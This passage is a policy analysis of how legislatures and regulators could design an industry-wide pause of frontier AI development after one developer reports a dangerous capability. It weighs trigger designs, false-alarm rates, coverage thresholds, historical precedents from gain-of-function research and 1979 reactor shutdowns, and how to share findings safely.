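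If the virology company followed the accord, its board would hear about the result. The four layers don't include a notice to the government or to the other five companies. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. One of them could raise a danger at a meeting, but an agreement to pause together would raise the antitrust problem again.

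The accord covers training, which many of the proposed laws leave out, and commits companies to employ outside evaluators whose findings a trigger could use. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

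Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". For a trigger, the standards are probably more important than the audits, because the regulator needs a common standard to confirm a finding.

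### What a legislature would have to add

California and New York could start by requiring developers to report a threshold finding within 72 hours, counted from the day the developer or its evaluator reaches the conclusion, even if the model stays in-house. The EU could add the same duty to its code. A legislature would also have to let officials tell other developers enough about the finding to explain an order, which current confidentiality rules don't clearly allow.

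That would still leave the regulator with a report but no power to restrict other developers. All the powers described above apply only to a company that broke its own framework, stayed out of a testing programme, or had a model that proved dangerous. A trigger has to make a finding about one developer's model a sufficient reason to restrict others. A short clause could do this. It might say, for example, that once the agency confirms that a model has reached a threshold, it may order every developer of a comparable model to suspend specified activities for up to 60 days while the agency tests those models.

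The legislature would then have to decide whether B can defend itself in court by arguing that nobody has shown its own model to be dangerous. If a judge can lift the order on that ground, B will be back at work within days and A, the reporting developer, will again be pausing alone. If the law excludes the defence, the state will be stopping a company that may have built nothing dangerous, and a court might be reluctant to accept that without a short time limit and a prompt test of B's model. A workable compromise might let B end its pause early if its model passes the test that A's model failed.

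## How one finding becomes an order that binds everyone

A law that lets a regulator stop developer B because of a finding about developer A's model must also specify when B has to stop and how it can resume work. There are three main designs. Under an automatic pause, every frontier developer stops as soon as the regulator receives A's notice. Under a rebuttable presumption, the law treats comparable models as dangerous once A has reported, and B stays paused until its own model passes a test. Under a discretionary order, B continues working until the regulator confirms the finding and decides that a pause is justified.

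| Design | When B stops | Typical error | What B can attack in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause on notice | Within a day or two | A faulty test stops everyone | The statute itself, for stopping a company without a hearing |
| Rebuttable presumption | Within a day or two, until it passes a test | A safe developer loses the time that testing takes, or a dangerous model passes | The fairness of the test, and of having to prove its model safe |
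| Discretionary order | Weeks or months later | The order comes too late or never | The evidence, the reasoning and the choice of companies |

If rivals are three weeks behind, as in the virology example, either of the first two designs would stop them in time, but a discretionary order that took 60 days would come 39 days too late.

An automatic pause may be easier to defend in court than it looks, because officials make no judgement about B that B could challenge. B would have to argue that the legislature may not stop a company because of a competitor's test, and that argument is harder to make if the pause is short. A discretionary order gives the regulator a written record to rely on, but also gives B's lawyers more to dispute.

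Existing emergency powers would probably be a weak basis for any of the three. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that nobody has ever used emergency statutes to slow a technology, that writing a new federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and that a single district judge could then freeze it. This is one reader's opinion, not legal authority, but it is a good reason to write the procedure into the statute and let the regulator update only the tests.

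The presumption also has a weakness, because a developer with a dangerous model could pass the test and resume work. Suppose there are six frontier developers, A's finding is sound, and the other five all have the same dangerous capability. If the test misses one dangerous model in ten, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring two independent passes would reduce that to about 5%.

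### How often a false alarm would stop the industry

Suppose the six developers each test four models a year, all 24 models are harmless, and the evaluation wrongly flags 2% of harmless models. (This excludes false reports meant to freeze a competitor.) The chance that all 24 pass is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so an automatic trigger would stop the whole industry by mistake in about 38% of years. If an independent repeat test clears nine in ten false alarms, the rate per model falls to 0.2%, and the yearly chance of a needless pause falls to 1 − 0.998²⁴, or about 5%.

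The 2% is an assumption, and it is probably too low if "we cannot rule it out" counts as a finding. At 10% per model, an automatic trigger would go off by mistake in 92% of years, and still in 21% of years with the repeat test.

A repeat test takes time and sometimes clears a dangerous model. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models, a single test misses 10%, and a rule that requires two positive results misses 19%, because only 81% test positive both times (0.9 × 0.9). The table compares three rules, assuming that the repeat test takes three weeks and a full pause lasts 60 days in total. The days lost are each developer's yearly average from false alarms, excluding any time the reporting developer pauses alone.

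| Rule | Needless full pause in a given year | Days lost a year | Are rivals stopped during the repeat test? | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on the first result, no repeat test | 38% | 29 | No repeat test | 10% |
| Repeat test, with everyone stopped meanwhile | 5% | 12 | Yes | 19% |
| Repeat test, with rivals at work meanwhile | 5% | 3 | No | 19% |

The middle rule seems best when rivals are close. Each developer loses about nine more days a year than under the last rule, but the middle rule removes the three-week gap in which the virology company's rivals would catch up. The regulator could also run a third test whenever the second found no danger, and order the pause if the third did find it. The regulator would then miss only about 11% of dangerous models, but it would order a needless pause in about 9% of years, and the third test would take more time.

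All of this assumes that the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. A second team that reuses the first team's questions will repeat its mistakes. A repeat test needs fresh questions, like those OpenAI wrote for Astra.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common dangerous models are. If one of the 24 models each year is dangerous, a positive first test is right about two times in three, and a positive repeat raises the probability to 95%. If a dangerous model appears only once in ten years, the probability is 16% after the first positive test and 63% after the second. A regulator therefore shouldn't impose a long pause based on a first result alone, however careful the developer that reported it.

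### How strong the evidence must be

The regulator has to decide what counts as too dangerous before it can judge a test. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* compares capability thresholds with thresholds that limit risk directly. A risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to use. In three weeks, a regulator could repeat the virologists' experiment but could hardly calculate how much the model had changed the chance of a pandemic. Risk estimates would be more useful earlier, when the regulator sets the capability thresholds.

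Alaga and Schuett suggest in *Coordinated Pausing* that a pause may be appropriate only if remedies after the event would be insufficient. A model that helps to design a pathogen would meet that condition, but one that helps with ordinary fraud might not, because courts can compensate victims and the developer can withdraw the model.

Longer restrictions can also require stronger evidence. If A cannot rule out a danger of that kind, its notice might justify a three-week standstill. A 60-day pause would require a result that independent testers had reproduced.

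### What an order must specify

An order must first specify which activities it stops. In the virology case, if a model matches A's model on a named set of biology tests, the regulator might forbid its developer to train it further, release it, or use it in research on new models. Companies could still serve customers with older models and work on safeguards. Naming the tests avoids arguments about which models are "similar", but every rival then has to run them at once. *Coordinated Pausing* passes on advice that developers prepare for interruptions by planning other projects for idle computers and not promising release dates.

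The standstill applies while the regulator checks the finding. It should lapse automatically, say after 21 days, if the regulator has not confirmed the finding. Otherwise a slow regulator could impose a long pause on suspicion alone.

The full pause needs its own time limit, perhaps 60 days including the standstill. When it expires, the regulator would ideally release developers whose models it had not tested in time, but keep restricting models that had failed the test. Releasing everyone would tempt developers to wait out the pause instead of fixing the problem.

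B could be released from the order by showing either that its model lacks the capability or that its safeguards contain it. The second is much harder to show. To establish with 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous requests, testers need about 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so even a perfect score would be open to dispute.

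The burden of proof could shift during the pause so that neither side could get its way by delaying. A's notice would be enough to start the standstill. Once the regulator confirmed the finding, B would have to prove its case, because B has the model and knows it best. To extend the pause beyond the limit for a model that had not failed, the regulator would have to show why the danger remained.

### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

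On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some gain-of-function research while it worked out new rules. The pause covered research that could be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals.

Laboratory accidents set off the pause. A few months earlier, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax in one incident and avian flu in another, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* traces the controversy back to two papers on H5N1 bird flu published in 2012. Neither accident was a threshold finding, and anthrax was not among the three viruses the pause covered. But the government took the accidents as a warning about biosafety in general and restricted laboratories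 that had reported none, just as an industry-wide trigger would restrict AI developers that had made no threshold finding.

The pause worked through federal funding. The U.S. Government (2014) explained in a November FAQ that affected work under existing contracts had stopped, while scientists with existing grants were only asked to pause voluntarily. Computer modelling, work on isolated genes, and most testing of natural viruses could continue. The pause did not cover privately funded research, though Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, later argued that it should. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a regulator would need legal powers to pause it.

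Officials had trouble deciding which research the pause covered. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists in charge whether the pause applied to their work. One flu researcher told a federal advisory committee that she had received a letter ordering her to stop work that included surveillance of circulating viruses, KCUR (2014) reported. The government said it did not intend to affect surveillance generally. The pause also halted work on a mouse model for testing MERS drugs and vaccines while people were still catching the disease. By December officials had allowed that work to restart, KPBS (2014) reported.

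The head of a funding agency could exempt research by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions. With nearly half exempted, either the original list was too broad or the exemption was too easy to get. The same wording would be risky in an AI pause, because a developer could argue that almost any frontier model was urgently necessary for national security.

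The government planned six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy, but the pause lasted 38 months. The advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment and finalised its recommendations in June 2016, after about 20 months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, and the health department did not publish its own framework until that December.

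This delay was possible because the pause was set to end only when the government adopted a new policy, and the one-year target had no legal force. The government had also set out to decide which experiments of this kind are worth their risks, which is a very broad question. A regulator that only had to decide whether a named model passed a named test could work faster.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued the framework (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The framework has eight criteria for funding a project, including that it has had an independent scientific review and that no safer method would be equally effective. The government had set up a procedure for judging each project but had not shown that the research was safe. Collins didn't regard the change as particularly significant.

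Critics doubted the procedure. Lipsitch pointed out that some questions can be answered only by a dangerous experiment, so a project designed to answer one would always meet the requirement that no safer method be available. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by publishing and trying out its release test before it needs to order a pause.

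### Would a cap on computing power work better?

The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can yet judge a model's danger well enough to base the pace of development on it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let companies proceed, and would approve dangerous models. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

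This objection applies less to the start of a trigger than to its end. A trigger starts with evidence of danger rather than safety, and other testers can repeat the virologists' comparison of two groups. But when B claims that its safeguards are adequate, it has to make the kind of case that Westover distrusts. Westover also warns that a rule based on approaching danger may slow development too late. And thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before any company had finished one.

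As a stopgap, Westover would restrict AI research without waiting for a finding. Developers might have to use only models at least six months old for this research, or limit the computing power they devote to it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how such a limit could work. Each company logs its computing jobs, classifies them by whether they help to make models more capable, and publishes the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI's own research.

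A cap replaces judgements about danger with judgements about what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean say they can't define this precisely and that many cases are borderline. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a developer that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

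The AI Futures Project is open to judgements about danger in principle. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the best system, if a government could run it well, would be a ceiling on risk enforced by outside assessors. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk a month, or about 11% over a year. They would start with simpler rules because a risk ceiling needs more preparation and is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block models, because he thinks even contested government judgements are better than leaving companies to weigh the risks themselves.

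The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues for acting only on evidence. It would set thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move resources to safety research, protection against new threats, or wider use of existing models. People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about how much automated research will speed up progress, so they might agree on a threshold even if only some of them expected anyone to reach it. A cap imposed now would have drawbacks even if the danger never appeared. However, IFP proposes incentives, so its argument supports conditional restrictions more than it supports a compulsory pause.

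Results from one economic model suggest that slowing capability research may matter less than expanding safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. When full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early reduces the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including limits on how much service customers may lose and how long a regulator may delay any capability. Still, it gives regulators a reason to care how companies use the computing power that a cap or a pause frees.

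For the virology company's problem, a cap would be a poor substitute for a trigger, because a rival could use its permitted 15% to finish the dangerous model. A cap, like a waiting period, is better suited to slowing AI progress in general. Both would need reliable records of how companies use their computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all restrictions on AI research need such records, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored computers. To enforce a standstill within a day or two of A's notice, a regulator would need the logging and the auditors in place before the notice arrived.

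## Which developers count as at the frontier

A regulator must know in advance which companies it may have to stop, so that it can have auditors in place before a notice arrives. A statute could identify them by the computing power they use for training, their revenue or research spending, their models' scores on general tests, how closely their models resemble the one that set off the pause, or by name. Existing laws use criteria like these to decide who must file reports, and a company wrongly included has some extra paperwork. Mistakes do more harm in a pause, because a company wrongly included may lose two months of work and one wrongly left out may finish the dangerous model.

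### Computing power

The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the current text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's count includes later fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

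A developer can't avoid a threshold based on training operations by not looking for dangers, but the number of operations has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Such models also do better the longer they reason, which a count of training operations doesn't capture.

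Which operations count is open to dispute. Suppose B uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for it. B is over California's line only if the operations used for the practice problems count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar doubts about runs that fail and restart, and about models that might keep learning after release.

The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can at least change the threshold itself. In California, legislators removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The state's Department of Technology instead recommends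 changes every year, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes, but only the legislature can enact them.

### Revenue and research spending

California places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York copied this figure when it amended the RAISE Act. The original act used spending on computing power instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

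A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it misses a laboratory that has rich investors and nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on research spending includes that laboratory. Sample wording by Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. A company might try to split itself up to stay below the threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) already addresses this by counting affiliates, which it defines by direct or indirect common control. A split would also be conspicuous because so few companies are near the frontier.

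Any financial cutoff has a weakness: it measures a company's size rather than how advanced its AI is. A company can spend $2 billion and still be a year behind, and another can catch up cheaply with a better method.

In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) combined the two kinds of line. A developer is covered if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. (A year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025), the company had suggested a revenue line of about $100 million.)

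Two hypothetical companies show how the combined test works. X has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, has no revenue and spends $1.2 billion on research. Y has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $200 million and spends $600 million on research. The combined test covers X but not Y, even though Y's model took nearly seven times as much computation. California's law covers Y but not X, because only Y's model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, though Y is too small for the law's heavier duties. Exempting a company of Y's size may be sensible for reporting, but in a pause Y could be the close rival that the reporting developer is worried about.

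Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that criteria based on capabilities may then make more sense. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, but a yearly review is slow for a pause when rival developers are weeks apart.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a financial cutoff because they think the law should primarily regulate companies. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through anything its maker does later, and regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

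They argue that developers constantly modify and combine their models, so a rule that applies to each "new" model needs a definition of newness that will soon be out of date. They also point to dangers that don't come from a model at all, such as a poorly guarded research secret or a saboteur on the staff. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no knowledge of secret biological data and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A regulator that looks at each model separately might find nothing to stop. Companies also change more slowly than models, and only five to ten companies in the United States were building frontier systems when the paper appeared.

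The point about combinations is the strongest of these for a pause. An order addressed to B as a company can forbid it to use any of its systems, together or separately, for the restricted work, and B can't avoid the order by renaming a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is less helpful for deciding who should stay paused. They want regulation that gathers evidence before anyone knows which capabilities are dangerous, and they oppose basing coverage on dangerous capabilities partly because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Much of that uncertainty is gone once a regulator has confirmed a finding, because it then knows the capability and has a test for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, which could well be the situation after a virology finding.

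### Scores on general tests

A regulator could identify frontier developers directly by how their models perform. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for a developer behind the frontier. The developer can rely on a few tests that take few resources as long as its models score below set marks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, score below set marks on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and have not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer has to evaluate its models more thoroughly and protect them better.

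METR leaves the qualifying scores blank but lists reference scores from 2024. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%. A qualifying score of 70% would have put o1-preview at the frontier but not GPT-4o. Many developers now behind the frontier would presumably pass a test set with those models in mind, so a regulator would have to keep replacing the tests.

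A developer can also influence its own scores. METR asks developers to try different tools and to read through the results for simple failures, because a careless test makes a model look weaker than it is. A company that would rather not count as at the frontier has little reason to do this.

The example of the virology company shows why a general score can be accurate and still be the wrong measure. Suppose B's model is the best in the world at mathematics, but B removed most biology from its training data. Any cutoff based on general capability would include B, though stopping B would add nothing to the pause. The real danger might be a small firm with a mediocre general model and a large collection of data from virus experiments. Only the third of METR's conditions, on biological data, would cover that firm.

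### Similarity, and the reactors of 1979

Alaga and Schuett propose stopping work on models "similar" to the one that failed, but they don't define "similar." US nuclear regulators had to define the word twice in 1979, once before the Three Mile Island accident and once after.

In October 1978 the owner of the Beaver Valley reactor reported that some of its pipes were under more stress than its safety documents allowed. On 8 March 1979 staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned why the original calculations had been wrong. A computer program had added up earthquake loads in a way that let forces in opposite directions cancel out. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same program for four other reactors. On 13 March the NRC ordered all five reactors to shut down within 48 hours, according to its *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping*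 (1979).

This was much closer to a threshold finding than to an incident, because no earthquake had struck and no pipe had broken. The regulator defined the class by the cause of the problem, regardless of a reactor's size or age. Denton (1979), the official who signed the orders for the two Surry reactors in Virginia, made their release conditional on the owner recalculating the stresses with a program that did not contain the error and repairing whatever fell short.

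The NRC issued the orders 138 days after the owner's report, but only five days after it understood the cause. It could move that fast because one firm had done the calculations and could say which other plants were affected. AI developers have no such firm in common, and they keep their methods secret from one another. The virology company may not know what made its model so good. Similarity of cause is a workable test only when the cause is known, for example if the capability came from a dataset that several developers bought or a base model that several adapted.

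Babcock & Wilcox made the reactor involved in the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March. The NRC concluded that the company's reactors were unusually sensitive to disturbances in the system that carries heat away from them. The NRC's *Task II.E.5* describes how the agency also required the owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants still under construction to propose changes. An AI regulator would likewise need to reach models still in training.

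The day after the accident, an environmental group petitioned to suspend the licences of a much wider class of plants. The petition, which Denton (1979) sent to the plants' owners in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)*, covered every pressurised water reactor, the general type to which Three Mile Island belonged. The NRC treated plants differently depending on their maker. Ross (1979) explains in *Relative Reliability Evaluation of B&W Plant Auxiliary Feedwater Systems* that the Babcock & Wilcox plants had orders setting out what they must do to run, while reactors by two other makers would continue operating based partly on reliability studies.

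Rancho Seco, one of the Babcock & Wilcox plants, belonged to Sacramento's public utility. The reactor was already down when an order of 7 May kept it shut until the utility had completed a list of short-term measures and NRC staff had confirmed them. Both conditions were met by 21 June, 45 days later. The utility could make longer-term modifications while the reactor ran. An AI regulator could divide its conditions in the same way, letting B resume once B's safeguards contained the danger and setting a deadline for a more lasting fix.

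Grouping by maker carries over less well to AI. Each frontier developer makes its own models, so a class of "models by the same company" would include only the reporting developer's models and perhaps models other companies had built on them.

### A list of names

A regulator with a list of frontier developers can send its orders within the hour, without first arguing over definitions. The EU already has a basis for such a list. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the model's size, data and computing power as the first criteria.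 The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

But officials can only list what they know about, and they may favour some companies over others. It also matters whether they name companies or models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). An order that names models is clear, but a rival with an equally capable model can ignore it.

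### Five hard cases

The table shows which of five kinds of developer each line would include after a virology finding. "Similarity" here means either a shared origin or a matching result on the virology test.

| Developer | Computing power | Money | General tests | Similarity | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model is unreleased | Yes, if the law counts training | Yes, if the company is large | Only with access to the model | Only with access to the model | Yes, if the list names companies |
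| Small model trained on a larger one's outputs | Usually no | Depends on the company | Yes, if it scores well | Yes | Not until someone adds it |
| Specialised biology model | No | Usually no | No | Yes, by the virology test | Not until someone adds it |
| Fine-tunes open weights | Unclear | Usually no | Yes, if the original scores well | Yes, if the original or the added data is dangerous | Not until someone adds it |
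| Has passed the same test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether a law covers the developer of an unreleased model depends on its wording. California covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A pause needs California's wording, because the rivals that matter most may not have released a model yet.

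Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. JD Supra reports that New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for distillation cost more than $5 million. Cooley notes that the amended law dropped that clause. A rule about companies still covers a model that a large developer distils from its own, but if a small outside firm does the distilling, regulators could spot the problem only by testing the model or tracing which model it was distilled from.

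A biology model of any size may fall outside California's law, because the law's definition of a foundation model requires "generality of output". METR warns that design tools for biology may need more evaluation than its template provides.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case for a compute threshold. SB 1047 would have covered a company that fine-tuned a large model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California Assembly. But training an open model with a trillion parameters on 5,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each would take only 3 × 10²⁰ operations for one pass, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A more promising approach, from one of the studies collected by the JRC (2025), the Commission's research centre, is to decide whether a modified model counts as new by how its behaviour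 has changed.

The rival that has passed the test has the best claim to be left out, provided the test was hard enough. METR would accept that a model can't do a task only after testers have tried as hard as a malicious user with full access might, including with extra training and better tools. A pass also goes out of date, so METR's template has the developer repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and sooner for a model trained with four times as much effective computing power. If B tested the model it sells but is already training a stronger one, the result doesn't apply to the new model.

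### Which line for which danger

No single cutoff handles all five cases, but a regulator can use different cutoffs for different purposes. It could use a broad, fixed one to decide which developers must keep logs, admit auditors and join the short standstill while it checks a finding. For this purpose, Anthropic's test would be better if meeting either condition were enough. A rule covering any developer over 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion in research spending would include both X and Y. Some harmless companies would lose three weeks, which is tolerable if false alarms are rare.

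The full pause needs a narrower line that depends on what the developer found.

| Finding | Best line for the full pause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Result on the confirmed test, whatever the model's size | Small or specialised models may have the capability |
| Cyberattacks | The same, with generous computing power for each attempt | Models do better with more time to reason |
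| Automated AI research | Research spending and computing power of the whole company | The danger depends on how many copies the company can run |
| A dangerous dataset, method or base model | Every model that used it | The cause is known, as with the piping program in 1979 |

The first two lines require a power to bring in companies outside the standstill. Otherwise the specialised biology firm would carry on however badly it did on the test. The regulator would still have to find such firms, and it would miss some. It would also leave out followers whose models don't yet have the capability, and they could use the pause to catch up.

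### How a developer could contest its inclusion

B might argue that it is below the fixed line, that its model lacks the capability, or that it never used the dangerous dataset. The regulator should be able to check the first claim in a day or two from accounts and computing logs. To check the second, it has to test the model, and to check the third, it has to inspect B's training records.

Existing procedures for contesting a classification or order are too slow for a short pause. In the EU, the provider of a model above the threshold can submit reasons why it poses no systemic risk, and the classification stands if the Commission finds them inadequate. If the Commission designated the model itself, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and a 60-day pause would end long before that. The owner of the Surry reactors had 20 days to answer the order or request a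 hearing, which would take up nearly all of a 21-day standstill.

Two features of the Surry order are worth copying, though. It took effect immediately, so the owner could not keep the reactors running by contesting it. It also limited any hearing to whether the shutdown should last until the owner had redone the calculations and made any repairs. A similar limit would keep B's lawyers from reopening the whole case for regulating AI.

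Anthropic proposes an expedited court review and a rule that the agency must hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard. The rule would let B also complain that the regulator had left out a third developer, C, with a similar model. If B is right, the better remedy is to stop C as well, since letting B resume would leave two dangerous models in development instead of one.

Outsiders may want to contest a release too. At Rancho Seco, the environmental group Friends of the Earth and some members of the utility's board asked for a hearing. The NRC granted one for those who could show that the matter affected them, but it let the reactor restart before the outcome, reasoning that it could act again if the hearing turned up a problem. That reasoning would hold for a model that stays on B's servers, but if B had released the weights for anyone to download, a hearing afterwards would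 come too late.

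## Sharing a dangerous finding without spreading the danger

Developer B needs to know something about developer A's finding to obey or contest a pause order. But some details of the finding could help others build the same model or the weapon the finding concerns. The regulator therefore has to decide separately what to tell officials, rival developers and the public.

### What each party needs

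In the virology case, the regulator needs the results, the test method, and enough detail about the model's size, data and training to judge which other models are similar. Rival developers need to know which capability is at issue and what to stop. The public needs to know that a pause is in force, which companies it binds and when it ends, because otherwise nobody could hold the regulator to account. Hardly anyone needs the virologists' actual plans for the pathogen.

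| Information | Regulator | Rival developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the restrictions begin |
| Activities to stop | Yes | Yes | In outline |
| A's test results | In full | Only that a model failed | No |
| Test questions and grading key | Its testers | No | No |
| A's data and training methods | What it needs for comparison | No | No |
| The virologists' plans | A few cleared specialists, at A's offices | No | No |

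Rivals have to find out whether their own models would fail the test, but it is safer for outside testers to run it than for the regulator to send it to them. The grading key for a test about making a pathogen is close to a recipe, and a rival that knew the questions could pass by training its model to answer them badly. The testers can bring the questions to each rival, run them on an isolated machine and give the rival only the score. This takes more staff than sending everyone a file, because the regulator needs a team for each developer.

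Telling fewer people also makes a leak less likely. Suppose each person who knows A's full results has a 0.5% chance of leaking them during a 21-day standstill. If 20 people at each of six developers know, the chance of at least one leak is about 45% (1 − 0.995¹²⁰). With three people at each, it falls to about 9%.

### What a notice gives away

Even a bare notice reveals that the capability is possible. A foreign laboratory would no longer doubt that current methods could produce such a model, and thieves would know whose weights to steal. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that malicious outsiders could intercept such reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. Close rivals probably learn little from the notice, since they expect to reach the capability within months. OpenAI, for example, was treating one of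 its models as High in cybersecurity two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, at least in principle. Kolt and colleagues would send details of a model's architecture, data and training only to government, and would share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a technique for aligning a model can be both a safeguard and a valuable capability.

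Their own list for biology shows how hard it is to separate the two. Rivals would receive details of how testers fine-tuned the model and of its scaffolding, the software and tools built around it. A rival could use these details to repeat the test, but they may also be what made a mediocre model dangerous. Rivals would also learn which biology papers a developer had left out of its training data, which would show anyone seeking dangerous information what to read. For an industry-wide pause, both items should go only to the regulator and its testers.

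Researchers at a rival can also infer methods from the order itself. If A's model learned virology from records of virus experiments, an order to stop training on such records reveals to five other companies that this training worked. The problem is worst when the regulator knows what caused the capability and wants to stop every model that shares that cause.

A regulator could avoid revealing developer A's dangerous finding to developer B by doing the comparison itself. Its auditors would check B's training logs against A's description and tell B only whether the pause order applies. To check whether both companies used the same dataset, the auditors could compare hashes, short codes computed from each file that in practice match only when the files are identical. Neither company would see the other's list, but the auditors would miss a reformatted copy of the data. If the order applied,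 B would have to obey it without knowing the full reason, so B's lawyers, or an expert acting for B, would need clearance to see that reason.

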